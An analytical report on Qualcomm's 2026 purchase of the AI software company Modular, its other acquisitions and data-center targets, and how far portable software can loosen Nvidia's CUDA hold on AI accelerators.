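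The AI300 will use a second version of that design. Counterpoint Research's *Qualcomm Unveils Data Center Roadmap at Investor Day 2026* forecasts that customers will receive samples in 2028 and reports Qualcomm's claim that the AI300 will have 54 times the AI200's effective bandwidth. Qualcomm also claims 4 to 8 times better performance per watt on memory bandwidth than current GPU systems, but GPUs will also have improved by 2028.

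These figures describe chips that customers could not yet test. SemiAccurate's *Qualcomm’s 2026 Investor Day Has Hidden Goodies* (2026) criticized the presentations for lacking the usual footnotes and disclosures. Cristiano Amon, Qualcomm's chief executive, acknowledged in July that many customers wanted to see working chips before deciding. By then Qualcomm had finished the first high-bandwidth design and sent it for manufacture. It expected to demonstrate the chip "in the coming quarters".

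The C1000 is a family of CPUs with more than 250 cores running at over 5 gigahertz. Qualcomm (2026) estimates from specifications that it will do more than twice as much work per watt as existing server CPUs, but the chip is not due until mid-2028. Meta has agreed to use several generations of Qualcomm's CPUs in its data centers.

Microsoft's commitment is less clear. Tony Pialis, who runs Qualcomm's data-center business, told investors that Microsoft would deploy high-bandwidth compute in its Azure data centers. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, then said in a recorded message that he looked forward to building on the technology together, but gave no quantity or date. Humain, a Saudi AI company, was Qualcomm's first data-center customer.

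The largest known deal came after the Modular purchase. On September 8, Qualcomm (2026) announced that it would develop several generations of custom chips with Amazon. The chips are for inference, and the companies will also work on optical links that carry up to 1.6 terabits a second, according to *Qualcomm, Amazon to develop custom chips for AI data centers* (2026).

Constellation Research's *Qualcomm lands AWS deal for custom chips, interconnects* (2026) reported that, as part of the deal, Amazon received a warrant, or right, to buy 25 million Qualcomm shares at $161.26 each. Amazon earns this right in stages until 2036, and some of the shares depend on its buying up to $60 billion of Qualcomm's products, according to SiliconANGLE. That would average up to $6 billion a year over ten years, but the warrant doesn't commit Amazon to those purchases.

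ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is also reportedly working with Qualcomm on chips. Qualcomm named no Chinese data-center customer on its July call, but when an analyst asked about US restrictions on trade with China, Amon said Qualcomm's current projects were not restricted and compared the company with others "providing solutions for China". This suggests that at least one customer is Chinese, so tighter export rules could threaten some of the planned revenue.

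### Targets and sales so far

Qualcomm had sold very little to data centers when it set these targets. In June it estimated its data-center revenue for fiscal 2026 at $0.3 billion. It wants $5 billion in fiscal 2027 and $15 billion by fiscal 2029.

Qualcomm began shipping AI processors for cloud data centers in October and forecast more than $650 million in data-center revenue for the December quarter, according to Prior (2026), in *Qualcomm (NASDAQ: QCOM) Faces Its First Real Data Center Test On February 2*. If it earns $650 million that quarter, the other three will have to average $1.45 billion, more than twice as much, to bring the year's total to $5 billion. Wheatley (2026), in *The chips are down*, mistakenly gives the $650 million as revenue for the September quarter.

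Qualcomm has some grounds for confidence about fiscal 2027. By July, it had purchase orders from both of its near-term custom-chip customers and had started making the wafers. It expects more than $1 billion from each. In November, Amon told analysts that supply, not demand, was limiting the business. But these two customers account for most of the $5 billion, so a delay at either would leave Qualcomm far short of that figure.

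Custom chips also earn less per dollar of sales. Palkhiwala said their gross margin would be significantly below the chip business's usual 48% to 50%, and would lower the overall gross margin by 1.5 to 2 percentage points. They should still raise the chip business's operating margin, presumably because the same engineering and sales costs would be spread over more revenue.

Modular probably has little effect on the 2027 target, because Qualcomm won both custom-chip contracts before it announced the purchase and the accelerators will contribute revenue only late in the year. Modular may matter more to the rise from $5 billion to $15 billion. Amon expects that growth to come from more custom chips and from the new accelerators and CPUs, so Qualcomm has to find buyers for the accelerators by fiscal 2029.

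### The AI software Qualcomm already had

Qualcomm had been making AI software for years. Its tools for phones converted a trained model to a suitable number format and compiled it for the Hexagon NPU. Its AI Hub website, which opened in 2024, supplied models already prepared for its chips. Customers of its Cloud AI 100 data-center cards used a separate development kit.

In 2022, Qualcomm grouped its tools under the name AI Stack and said that developers could move models between its different kinds of device. It made a similar promise when it announced the Modular deal. If AI Stack had fully made this possible, Qualcomm would have had much less reason to pay billions for Modular.

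Modular's software only matched the speed of the existing software when running Gemma 4 on the Cloud AI 100 Ultra, so speed was not the existing software's main weakness, at least on popular models.

A bigger weakness was that the tools worked only on Qualcomm's chips. Its open-source Hexagon-MLIR compiler also targeted only Qualcomm's NPUs. A company that already used Nvidia's GPUs had to learn Qualcomm's tools before it could find out whether a Qualcomm accelerator was worth buying. Qualcomm had a software layer between models and chips, but not one that people used on other makers' hardware, so Evertiq's judgment that it lacked such a layer is too strong.

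Pialis told investors that the industry's three bottlenecks were memory, software and connectivity. Qualcomm had designed high-bandwidth compute to address memory and had bought Alphawave's technology for connectivity, and he said that Modular would help with software.

### Easier moves from Nvidia

Tim Davis, Modular's co-founder, described its platform at the investor day as "the portable alternative to Nvidia's software stack". This portability appeals to Qualcomm because it lets customers change software and hardware at different times. A company could move its models to MAX while keeping its Nvidia GPUs, check that everything works, and later try the same models on a Qualcomm accelerator.

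The hard part of the move is converting CUDA kernels and unusual models, and it comes first. Qualcomm can shorten this work by paying for more ready-made models and kernels, but it cannot eliminate the work entirely.

Once a customer has made the change, it can also move to AMD's GPUs, which Modular's software supported more fully in August than Qualcomm's accelerators. Qualcomm would benefit only if its chips were cheaper or better for the work. It has few data-center customers so far, so it may reasonably accept that risk for the chance to win many more.

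### Good performance on the day a chip ships

Qualcomm's yearly release schedule makes its promise of day-zero performance valuable. If each accelerator has about 12 months before its successor arrives and engineers need six months to tune the software, customers get the chip's full speed for only half that time.

Owning Modular should help here. Engineers can start on a compiler and kernels before a chip exists, using simulators and confidential details of the design. A chip maker would hesitate to share those details with an independent company that also worked for AMD and Nvidia. Modular's engineers should also find it easier to work with Qualcomm's hardware teams, which had already helped with the Cloud AI 100, now that they have the same employer.

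The AI250 will be the first real test. Modular took less than six months to go from its first Gemma 4 kernels to a live service on an existing card, and Qualcomm closed the deal about a year before the AI250's planned launch. That seems to be enough time to support a few important models. Supporting hundreds of models well is a much larger job, especially with the AI250's unusual memory layout.

### One software layer from device to data center

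Amon expects AI work to be divided between devices and data centers. A phone might handle a simple request itself and send a harder one to the cloud. If devices and data centers used the same software, a developer could learn one set of tools, and Qualcomm could maintain one compiler for all its chips.

Developers could use the same language, tools and some of the same kernels for phones and data centers. The benefit would be limited, though, because phones and data centers would usually run different models, and developers would still have to prepare and test both models.

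Qualcomm itself might gain more, because its chips for phones, cars, laptops and data centers all need similar software. As a hypothetical example, if ten product teams each had 50 people working on compilers and kernels, and a common layer let each team manage with 30, Qualcomm would free up 200 engineers. Such savings don't depend on outside developers changing their habits.

The claim mostly described a plan. In August, the common layer still did not support phone and laptop NPUs, so it did not cover most of the devices that Qualcomm sells.

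### Ties with developers

Amon told investors that he wanted to make Qualcomm a "developer-first company". Modular puts Qualcomm in contact with developers who have never bought a Qualcomm chip, and with the companies that make models. When MAX supports a new model on its release day, Modular has often worked with the model's maker beforehand. Qualcomm can learn from this work what future models will need and design its chips accordingly.

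Pialis said he spent the morning of the announcement taking calls from hyperscalers (companies that run enormous cloud data centers) and other customers who wanted to use Modular's technology. However, he was promoting the deal, and the calls may not lead to orders.

It is also unclear how much a large following among developers will help sell Qualcomm's data-center chips. A few very large companies buy most of them, and their own specialists test the hardware. Developers have more influence over Qualcomm's industrial business, which has more than 38,000 customers, many of them presumably too small to have such specialists. But that business sells edge chips, which Modular's software did not yet support.

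### Does better performance per watt make inference much cheaper?

In its June announcement, Qualcomm said performance per watt "drives the cost of inference". A rough calculation for one accelerator shows when that is true.

Suppose the accelerator costs $25,000 and lasts four years, or $6,250 a year. Including its share of the server and cooling, it draws 1.5 kilowatts all year, which comes to 13,140 kilowatt-hours. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about $1,050 a year. The building and its power equipment cost $12,000 per kilowatt and last 15 years, which adds $1,200 a year. These prices are illustrative, and the calculation leaves out staff, networking and interest.

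| Cost per year | Standard accelerator | Same speed, half the power | Same power, 15% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | $6,250 | $6,250 | $6,250 |
| Electricity | $1,050 | $525 | $1,050 |
| Building and power equipment | $1,200 | $600 | $1,200 |
| Total | $8,500 | $7,375 | $8,500 |
| Cost per token (standard = 100) | 100 | 87 | 87 |

Halving the chip's power use, which doubles performance per watt, cuts the cost of each token by 13%. An 18% discount on the chip's price has the same effect, as does a 15% gain in speed at the same power, because the buyer gets more tokens from the same chip. With these figures, Qualcomm's claim emphasizes the wrong factor, since the purchase price makes up nearly three-quarters of the cost.

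The result changes if the owner cannot get more electricity. When power is scarce and demand is strong, performance per watt can matter more than anything else. A site limited to 15 megawatts can power 10,000 of the standard accelerators or 20,000 that use half the power. Suppose that each earns $15,000 a year from selling tokens. The standard chips would bring in $150 million and cost $85 million, leaving $65 million. The efficient ones would bring in $300 million and cost $147.5 million, leaving $152.5 million. With the software that makes them 15% faster, the standard chips would still leave only $87.5 million.

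Phones are another exception. The owner pays for the electricity, but a model that drains the battery or overheats the phone isn't much use, no matter how cheap the chip is.

Qualcomm's hardware would have to provide most of any large gain in performance per watt. Software can also help, and a 15% gain would be worthwhile, but Modular's software had not produced such a gain for Gemma 4 on the Cloud AI 100 Ultra.

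### Did Qualcomm mainly buy the engineers?

Qualcomm may have mainly wanted Modular's team. Few people know how to build compilers for AI chips, and Modular employed an unusual number of them, including the creator of LLVM. The purchase price came to about $21 million for each of Modular's roughly 150 employees.

Qualcomm seems to have wanted Modular's people. It made $700 million of the payment to executives depend on four more years of work, and it put Chris Lattner in charge of its advanced AI software generally. Modular published its compiler's code after the sale, so the code alone gives Qualcomm little advantage over its competitors, but the people who understand it best now work for Qualcomm. Palkhiwala welcomed "a world-class team" when the deal closed.

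But the price was high if Qualcomm only wanted to hire engineers. Paying 150 compiler engineers $2 million a year each for four years would have cost $1.2 billion, well under half of what Qualcomm paid for Modular. Qualcomm would have had to find them one by one, though, and they would have started without Modular's four years of work or its users. Qualcomm also kept Modular's products, names and cloud service, and Modular went on supporting other makers' chips. A company that wanted only the engineers would probably have moved them all to its own projects. Most likely, Qualcomm wanted both a working platform and the team that could adapt it quickly, since each was worth less without the other.

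Licensing the software would have been far cheaper. Modular already supported other companies' chips, and Qualcomm could have paid it to add the Hexagon accelerators. A contract for 50 engineers at $500,000 each would have cost $25 million a year, so the $3.1 billion purchase price would have covered more than a century of that work. Before the deal was announced, Modular had also committed to open-sourcing its compiler, so Qualcomm could have waited and used it for free.

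Owning Modular gives Qualcomm control that a contract would not have. Under a contract, Modular could still have put AMD's or Nvidia's next chip first, run short of money or sold itself to a competitor. There is no public evidence of a rival bid, but a company that planned to base its accelerators on Modular's software had good reason to worry about one. Ownership also makes it much easier to share secret chip designs.

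Qualcomm could also have built a platform itself. It had the money, having spent $43 billion on research, sales and administration over the previous five fiscal years, excluding items such as pay in shares. It also had compiler engineers and an open-source project to start from, but building a platform would have taken too long. Modular had needed about four years to reach its position in 2026, and a Qualcomm project that began that summer and took as long would have finished in 2030, after the target year Qualcomm had set. Qualcomm could have built software for only its own accelerators sooner, but it had already learned from AI Stack how hard it was to attract developers that way.

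Whether the time saved was worth the price depends on how many chips Modular helps to sell. Qualcomm is aiming for a 30% operating margin in its chip business in fiscal 2029. At that margin, Modular would have to bring in about $2 billion of extra revenue a year to earn back $3.1 billion in five years, before counting its own running costs. That extra revenue equals about 14% of the data-center target for 2029, and most of it would probably have to come from the accelerators.

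## Where does Modular fit among Qualcomm's other acquisitions of 2025 and 2026?

Modular was the largest of at least nine businesses that Qualcomm bought in the ten months to July 2026. Alphawave, which makes high-speed connections for chips, was the only other one that cost more than $1 billion. Both support Qualcomm's move into data centers, while most of the smaller purchases support its older markets.

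| Company | Date | Price | What it makes | Use to Qualcomm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge Impulse | Announced March 2025 | Not disclosed | Tools for building small AI models for devices | Edge software, developers |
| MovianAI | Announced April 2025 | Not disclosed | Generative AI research, formerly part of Vietnam's VinAI | AI researchers |
| Autotalks | Completed June 2025 | Not disclosed | Chips that let vehicles exchange safety messages | Connections for cars |
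| Alphawave | Announced June 2025, completed December 18, 2025 | $2.3 billion | High-speed wired connections, custom chips | Connections for data centers |
| Arduino | Announced October 2025 | Not disclosed | Small circuit boards and programming tools | Developers |
| Ventana | Announced December 10, 2025 | Not disclosed | RISC-V server processors | Processor design |
| Modular | Announced June 24, 2026, completed July 28, 2026 | About $3.1 billion | AI software for many makers' chips | Software, developers |

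Qualcomm reported buying seven businesses besides Alphawave in the nine months to June 28, 2026, for $1.1 billion in total. It did not name them, but Ventana is almost certainly one and Arduino probably another. The seven cost an average of $157 million each, about a twentieth of Modular's price.

Qualcomm spent $1.6 billion in cash on acquisitions and other investments in those nine months, and $6.8 billion on share buybacks. The first figure is low because Qualcomm paid for most of Alphawave in stock, as it later did for Modular. In the same months of the previous fiscal year, it spent $711 million on acquisitions and investments. That period probably includes the closing of the Edge Impulse, MovianAI and Autotalks deals, so the three together were much smaller than Alphawave.

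### What Alphawave, Ventana, Arduino and Edge Impulse add

Alphawave was a London-listed company run by Tony Pialis, who now heads Qualcomm's data-center business. Its circuits turn data from inside a chip into a very fast stream of signals, send the stream over a few wires and rebuild the data at the other end. According to Qualcomm, Alphawave also sold custom chips and chiplets, small chips that a manufacturer combines in one package.

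These connections matter because large AI models often run on several accelerators at once. Suppose a model has 60 layers, and in each layer the accelerators exchange two lists of 8,192 numbers for every user, at two bytes per number. That is about 2 megabytes per user for each token, or 200 megabytes for 100 users. A link that carries 50 gigabytes a second would take 4 milliseconds to move this data, and a 400-gigabyte link would take half a millisecond. If the accelerators need 10 milliseconds for the rest of the work and have to wait for the data, the faster link makes the whole system a third faster.

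Ventana designed server processors based on RISC-V, an instruction set that anyone can use without paying for a license. Converge Digest's *Qualcomm acquires Ventana Micro Systems for RISC-V CPUs* reports that the startup was founded in 2018 and was based in Cupertino, California. Qualcomm (2025) said Ventana's team would complement the work on Oryon, Qualcomm's own processor design, which uses the British company Arm's instruction set.

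NAND Research's *Research Note* on the deal argued that Ventana gives Qualcomm an option beyond Arm. For now, that option is probably most useful in negotiations with Arm, where Qualcomm can be firmer if it has a team that could build an alternative. But customers would have to recompile and test their programs to use a server processor with a different instruction set. Modular's compiler could ease that work for AI code written in Mojo, but not for the databases and websites that server CPUs also run.

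Arduino and Edge Impulse serve people who build devices. Arduino's inexpensive boards are popular with students, hobbyists and engineers making prototypes, and the company reported more than 33 million users when it announced the sale. Edge Impulse helps developers collect sensor data, train a small model on it and shrink the model to fit a device. A factory engineer might use such a model to detect a failing motor from its vibrations.

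On the day Qualcomm announced the Arduino acquisition, Arduino introduced the UNO Q, a board with a Qualcomm processor. A developer who builds a prototype on that board may later order Qualcomm chips for the finished device, although many Arduino projects never become commercial products.

### Goodwill and the price of Alphawave

Qualcomm's preliminary figures for Alphawave show how large goodwill, the part of a price that covers no separately listed asset, can be:

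| | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Finished technology and similar assets | 239 |
| Technology still in development | 107 |
| Cash and other assets | 339 |
| Debts and other liabilities | −621 |
| Net value of the listed items | 64 |
| Goodwill | 2,210 |
| Purchase price | 2,274 |

Goodwill made up 97% of the price of Alphawave because the company's liabilities offset most of its listed assets. Those assets included technology that Qualcomm valued at up to $346 million.

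Qualcomm attributes the goodwill mainly to Alphawave's workforce and to extra sales it expects from combining the two companies. It does not say how much each contributes, but the expected sales probably matter more. As an illustration, if Alphawave had 1,000 employees and Qualcomm would have needed $300,000 to recruit and train a replacement for each, the workforce would account for $300 million, or 14% of the goodwill. Most of the rest would come from the expected sales.

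That business was still losing money in mid-2026. Qualcomm reports its data-center unit together with a few small operations, including its government work. Their combined revenue tripled from $54 million in the June quarter of 2025 to $165 million a year later, but their pretax loss grew from $10 million to $214 million. A loss was to be expected, because Qualcomm was paying to develop chips it had not begun to sell. The figures do not separate Alphawave from the rest.

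If the expected sales don't arrive, a write-down of the goodwill would reduce Qualcomm's reported profit but not its cash. Qualcomm's goodwill grew from $6.3 billion in 2020, according to OpenCapital, to $14.3 billion in June 2026, equal to about half of its shareholders' equity.

Modular will add to this total. Goodwill was about two-thirds of the price of the seven smaller businesses and nearly all of Alphawave's. If Modular's share is between those two and its accounting purchase price is about $2.8 billion, the deal will add $1.9 billion to $2.7 billion of goodwill. Qualcomm may find it hard to assign a high value to software that Modular now gives away as a separate asset, so the amount is more likely to be in the upper part of that range.

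Qualcomm assigned all of Alphawave's goodwill to its data-center unit. It assigned $661 million of the $737 million in goodwill from the seven smaller businesses to its main chip business, which covers phones, cars and IoT. Qualcomm has therefore used a few large deals to enter data centers and many small ones to strengthen its position in existing markets.

### How the Alphawave and Modular deals compare

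Qualcomm took about six months to complete the Alphawave purchase, but only 34 days to complete Modular's. Because Alphawave was a listed British company, the deal needed a shareholder vote and High Court approval as well as regulatory clearances. Modular was private, so Qualcomm had to reach agreement with far fewer owners.

The published prices, $2.3 billion for Alphawave and $3.1 billion for Modular, cover different things. Alphawave's excludes $293 million of executives' shares that Qualcomm treats as pay, while Modular's includes all such shares. Qualcomm also took on $278 million of Alphawave's convertible debt and received $51 million of its cash. Counting the shares, debt and cash, Alphawave cost about $2.8 billion, which makes Modular about 11% more expensive instead of 36%. Modular's own cash and debts would change the comparison slightly.

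Qualcomm paid for Alphawave with 11 million shares and $301 million in cash, and for Modular with 18 million shares and little or no cash. Some of the Alphawave shares were "exchangeable shares" in a subsidiary, and holders can swap each one for a Qualcomm share. Companies often use this structure for Canadian sellers, who can delay the tax on their gains until they make the swap.

Executives received about 4 million shares in each of the Modular and Alphawave deals. The conditions seem stricter at Modular, where Qualcomm describes all of these shares, worth about $700 million, as subject to four years of service. At Alphawave, it applies a service requirement only to the shares it counts as pay. If so, Modular's executives could lose more than twice as much as Alphawave's by leaving early.

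Four years after closing is December 2029 for Alphawave and July 2030 for Modular. Both dates fall after the end of fiscal 2029, the year of Qualcomm's $15 billion data-center target, so the leaders of the two teams have a reason to stay until then. That incentive could weaken earlier if they earn some shares each year, and it does little to keep the other engineers, on whom much of the work depends.

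### Nuvia as a test

Qualcomm's 2021 purchase of Nuvia is the best test of whether the company can turn a costly startup's work into products. Former Apple chip engineers founded Nuvia in 2019 to design server processors, and it had no products on the market when Qualcomm bought it for $1.4 billion.

Qualcomm used Nuvia's designs for laptops first. It completed the purchase in March 2021 and presented the first chip with Oryon processor cores in October 2023. The first laptops with that chip went on sale in June 2024, 39 months after closing, though Qualcomm had originally aimed for 2023. Oryon then reached Qualcomm's leading phone chip in late 2024, so the purchase produced something Qualcomm could sell in large numbers.

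The server processor, which was Nuvia's original goal, is taking much longer. Qualcomm's C1000 is due in mid-2028, more than seven years after the purchase. The delay is due more to Qualcomm's decision to put laptops and phones first than to its engineers.

Modular already had working software and users, and it announced support for Qualcomm's accelerators within weeks. Alphawave was also already selling products. If Modular instead took 39 months to produce results, as Nuvia did, they would arrive in October 2029, just after fiscal 2029 ends. Ventana is more like Nuvia, because a new processor takes years to design, test and manufacture. On Nuvia's schedule, the first product based on Ventana's work would appear around March 2029.

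Oryon could also reduce Qualcomm's payments to Arm. Techyes' *Qualcomm legal battle win arm chip licensing* (2024) reports that Qualcomm projected savings of up to $1.4 billion a year in internal documents. At that rate, the savings would have covered the purchase price in a year, before engineering costs. The projection helps explain why Arm fought the deal, but Qualcomm has not published the actual savings.

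### The dispute with Arm

Qualcomm and Nuvia each had an architecture license from Arm, which lets the holder design its own processors for Arm's instruction set. Arm argued that Nuvia's license had ended and that Qualcomm had to stop using and destroy the designs made under it. This demand could have forced Qualcomm to abandon Oryon. Qualcomm replied that its own license covered the designs.

Arm sued in August 2022. In December 2024, a jury in Delaware found that Qualcomm had not breached Nuvia's license and that Qualcomm's own license covered processors with Nuvia's designs. The jury could not agree on whether Nuvia itself had breached its license. The judge decided that question in Nuvia's favor in September 2025, and Arm appealed the next day. The appeal was still pending in July 2026, according to Qualcomm.

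Arm had also threatened to end Qualcomm's own license. It gave Qualcomm 60 days' notice in October 2024 to correct alleged breaches, then withdrew the notice in January 2025 while reserving its rights.

Qualcomm sued Arm separately in April 2024, saying that Arm had failed to deliver things its license required, and later added other claims. On October 13, 2026, a jury found that Arm had breached a license agreement and interfered in Qualcomm's relationship with Meta (Law360, *Qualcomm Secures $2 In License Breach, Interference Trial*). The jury rejected Qualcomm's other four claims and set the damages at $2 (EconoTimes, *Qualcomm Wins Two Claims Against Arm, but Jury Awards Just $2*, 2026).

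The $2 award suggests that the jury saw little proven financial harm. Meta had, after all, already agreed to use Qualcomm's CPUs. The case could still be worth more to Qualcomm because the judge could suspend royalty fees for five years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm wins architecture breach verdict against Arm but gets just $2*.

Qualcomm has therefore kept the right to use what it bought, subject to Arm's appeal, but only after more than four years of litigation. It faces less risk of this kind with Modular, which has published most of its important code under licenses of its own choosing. But Modular depends on chip makers for drivers and technical help, and a court cannot easily force Qualcomm's competitors to cooperate.

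### The talks with Tenstorrent

Qualcomm may also have considered buying Tenstorrent, which makes AI accelerators and designs RISC-V processors and is led by the well-known chip designer Jim Keller. Shilov (2026), in *Qualcomm mulls taking over Jim Keller's Tenstorrent, report claims*, asked why Qualcomm would want the company. The Next Web's *Intel and Qualcomm circle Tenstorrent as the NVIDIA-alternative trade comes due* then cited a Bloomberg report that Intel and Qualcomm had each held early takeover talks. Investors had valued Tenstorrent at $3.2 billion the previous year.

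In late June, Keller confirmed meeting the chief executives of both companies and hoping for a big deal. But the deal Keller described was a license for Tenstorrent's processor designs, according to 快科技's *Zen架构之父回应收购传闻* (2026), and Tenstorrent was planning to go public. In July, Keller told reporters in Tokyo that there had been no acquisition talks with Qualcomm, according to Farooque's *Qualcomm's Tenstorrent Deal Looks Less Likely* (2026).

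These accounts can be partly reconciled. The people who spoke to reporters may have mistaken meetings about a license for the start of a takeover, or the talks may have been too informal for Keller to count. Keller also had a reason to play down a sale because he was preparing a stock listing. No purchase seems to have followed by early December 2026.

Tenstorrent would have given Qualcomm a second line of accelerators, more RISC-V designers in addition to those from Ventana, and another set of AI software alongside Modular's. It would have cost a reported $8 billion to $10 billion, about three times as much as Modular, and overlapped with much of what Qualcomm already had.

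### The gaps that Modular fills and those that remain

Modular supplies the part of Qualcomm's data-center system that its other purchases lack: software that customers can use before they own a Qualcomm chip.

| Part of the system | Where Qualcomm got it | What it still lacked in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | Nuvia, Ventana | A current server CPU on sale |
| Accelerator | Its own designs | Evidence that the new memory design works at scale |
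| Connections | Alphawave | Evidence that large groups of its accelerators work well together |
| Software | Its own tools, Edge Impulse, Modular | Modular support for phone and laptop NPUs |
| Developers | Arduino, Edge Impulse, Modular | Tools that connect the three communities |

Connections between chips need software as well as hardware. Qualcomm's older accelerator card, for example, lost time running Gemma 4 because its software sent data between chips through the host computer. Alphawave can provide faster links for future products, and Modular's engineers are good candidates to write software that uses them well. The two large purchases may therefore be worth more together than separately.

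The three developer communities will be harder to combine. The classic Arduino Uno has 2 kilobytes of working memory, while the version of Gemma 4 that Modular ran needs about 60 gigabytes, 30 million times as much. A hobbyist who writes programs for the Uno has little use for a server that handles thousands of chatbot users. The UNO Q is a more plausible board for all three communities to use, because it has at least 2 gigabytes of memory and can run small language models. Qualcomm could start by letting developers prepare a model in Edge Impulse and compile it for that board with Modular's software.

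## Can portable software weaken the hold of Nvidia's CUDA?

Portable software can already weaken CUDA's hold on companies that run well-known language models, because those models need a limited set of kernels and several free programs provide them for chips from more than one maker. Portable software helps much less when a company has years of its own CUDA code, and it cannot match what Nvidia gains by designing its chips, networks and software together.

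Nvidia remains far ahead in AI accelerators. Estimates of its share run from about 70% to 86%, depending on whether they count revenue or units and which chips they include. The research firm IDC puts the 2026 figure near 81%, according to SentiSense's *Nvidia Dominates AI Chip Markets Amid Rising Demand*. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to July 2026 was $96.2 billion, 106% more than a year earlier.

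More than 7.5 million developers use CUDA or Nvidia's other software tools, according to the *Business* section of Nvidia's February 2026 annual filing. Most of them probably never write a kernel, so the number measures familiarity with Nvidia's tools more than dependence on CUDA code.

### The parts of CUDA's advantage

CUDA's advantage has at least six parts, and a portable compiler can replace only some of them.

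| Part | What customers get | Can a portable compiler replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned libraries | Fast kernels for common operations | Yes, if someone writes equally fast ones for each chip |
| Tools | Ways to find errors and slow steps | Partly, because each chip needs its own measurements |
| Trained programmers | People to hire | Partly, because they have to learn a new language |
| Existing code | Programs that already work | No, someone has to translate or rewrite them |
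| Early support for new models | Good speed soon after a release | Only if its engineers do the work in time |
| Design together with the chips | Software that is ready for new hardware features | No, unless the chip maker cooperates |

A replacement for Nvidia's libraries has to perform well on every operation a model uses. *CuTeGen* (2026), a paper on AI-written kernels, notes that PyTorch is very hard to beat on common operations because it sends them straight to hand-tuned libraries such as cuBLAS and cuDNN. If a rival matches Nvidia on the kernels that take up 90% of the running time but takes five times as long on the rest, the whole model takes 40% longer to run.

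Existing code is harder to replace because much of it is private. Nvidia says it supports 6,000 applications, and companies have also written millions of lines of their own CUDA code. In internal documents, Amazon described CUDA as a major obstacle to the adoption of its Trainium and Inferentia chips, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达护城河告急* (2026), citing Business Insider.

More than half of Nvidia's engineers work on software, so Nvidia can release a new hardware feature together with kernels that use it. Some of these features then become standards. Nvidia's 4-bit number format, NVFP4, is fast becoming the usual choice for 4-bit models, and AMD's next accelerator, the MI455X, supports it natively, which the current MI355X does not. AMD has therefore had to follow Nvidia's choice of format even for customers who never write CUDA code.

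### Translating CUDA programs

AMD's language HIP copies CUDA C++ so closely that a tool can convert much of a program by renaming functions, such as changing `cudaMalloc`, which reserves memory, to `hipMalloc`. The tool cannot fix code that depends on how Nvidia's chips work. Nvidia's GPUs run threads in groups of 32, while AMD's data-center GPUs have used groups of 64, so a kernel that adds numbers across a group may give wrong answers after conversion.

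The MI455X switches to groups of 32, according to *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis. That should make conversion easier, but AMD now has to rewrite many of its own kernels because the new chip's instruction set also differs from the MI355X's.

HIP is the most established translation method, and ROCm, the AMD platform that includes it, has improved quickly. In its first article on AMD's software, SemiAnalysis gave AMD no chance of closing the gap with Nvidia. In July 2026, Shan and colleagues gave AMD a "great chance" of doing so, provided it could solve its manufacturing problems and find enough GPUs for its own programmers.

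ZLUDA, an open-source project, is designed to run compiled CUDA programs on AMD GPUs without the source code. It replaces Nvidia's driver and compiles the program's PTX, Nvidia's intermediate code, for the AMD GPU. AMD funded the work until early 2024 and later asked the developer to withdraw the code. The developer then restarted the project with another backer, but at the end of 2025 ZLUDA still covered only part of CUDA.

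SCALE, from the British company Spectral Compute, compiles unmodified CUDA source code for AMD GPUs. SCALE and ZLUDA both need substitutes for Nvidia's closed libraries, and they mostly redirect calls to AMD's libraries instead. Nvidia's license terms forbid reverse-engineering the output of its tools to run it on other makers' chips. This poses more of a legal risk for ZLUDA than for SCALE, which starts from the developer's own source code.

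Of these approaches, only translation deals directly with existing code. But a translated kernel keeps the tile sizes and data movements that its author chose for an Nvidia GPU, so it may run slowly until somebody tunes it.

### Standards, compilers and kernel languages

Any chip maker can adopt the OpenCL and SYCL standards. An OpenCL program includes its kernels as source code, and each chip's driver compiles them when the program runs. SYCL lets programmers write the CPU and GPU parts of a program together in ordinary C++. OpenCL is still common for image processing on phones. Intel bases its oneAPI platform on SYCL, which some supercomputer centers also use. Neither standard is widely used to run language models.

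XLA and TVM compile whole models. Google's XLA combines the operations in a model's graph and produces code for the chip. It is the main way to program Google's TPUs, and Amazon's software for Trainium also accepts XLA graphs. TVM, which began at the University of Washington, separates each calculation from the schedule for carrying it out, then tries many schedules on the real chip and keeps the fastest. TVM remains open source, but in 2024 Nvidia bought OctoAI, the company TVM's creators had founded.

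Triton, which OpenAI released in 2021, is Mojo's closest competitor. A programmer writes Python-like code that describes the work on one tile of data, and the compiler divides that work among threads. PyTorch's compiler generates Triton kernels, so many people use Triton without knowing it. Triton runs on Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs, and other chipmakers, including Qualcomm, have adapted it to their chips.

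Code in such languages still needs tuning for each chip. AMD changed two settings in the kernels behind FlexAttention, a PyTorch feature for writing variations on attention, and raised throughput on its MI350X by as much as 2.63 times, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Tuning Lifts MI350X FlexAttention FP16 Throughput Up to 2.63x*. AMD did not change the programming interface or the algorithm. In a real workload on 16 GPUs, the delay from attention fell by 41%.

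### Serving software that hides the chip

Most developers get portability from PyTorch and from servers such as vLLM and SGLang, which pick kernels to suit the chip. This doesn't make the kernels portable, but for someone who only wants to run a popular model, the result is similar.

vLLM's support for AMD's GPUs has become serious. It now has seven ways to run attention on them, and recent work raised throughput by 1.2 to 4.4 times, according to Shan and colleagues. The weak point is testing. The project refuses a code change if it fails certain tests, and AMD wanted at least 90% as many of these blocking tests for its GPUs as Nvidia has by its July 2026 event. It missed that goal after its managers moved GPUs away from the team. Without such tests, a change that works on Nvidia's GPUs can break AMD's without anyone noticing until users complain.

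Modular combines several of these approaches in MAX and Mojo, so one company can fix a problem at whichever layer causes it. But Modular competes with Triton and vLLM, which many developers already use and which AMD and Nvidia both help improve. As with most of the other approaches, someone also still has to rewrite existing CUDA kernels.

### Why earlier attempts fell short

Chris Lattner's 2025 series *Democratizing AI Compute*, a history of these efforts, ends by presenting Modular as the solution, so its account of the competitors needs checking.

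Lattner blames OpenCL's failure largely on its design by a committee of rival companies. According to a summary of *What about OpenCL and CUDA C++ alternatives?*, the standard changed too slowly for AI, and the companies' versions drifted apart because they had no shared reference implementation. In *Why do HW companies struggle to build AI software?* (2025), he describes CUDA as a strategy for keeping competitors "perpetually two years behind".

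SemiAnalysis' timeline for one important technique supports the two-year figure. From early 2024, open software for Nvidia's GPUs could split the stages of serving a model across many machines. AMD published its first instructions for a comparable setup in January 2026. Shan and colleagues also agree that chip makers spend too little on software. They found that AMD's programmers had less than a tenth of the stable GPU capacity that Nvidia's had for internal development.

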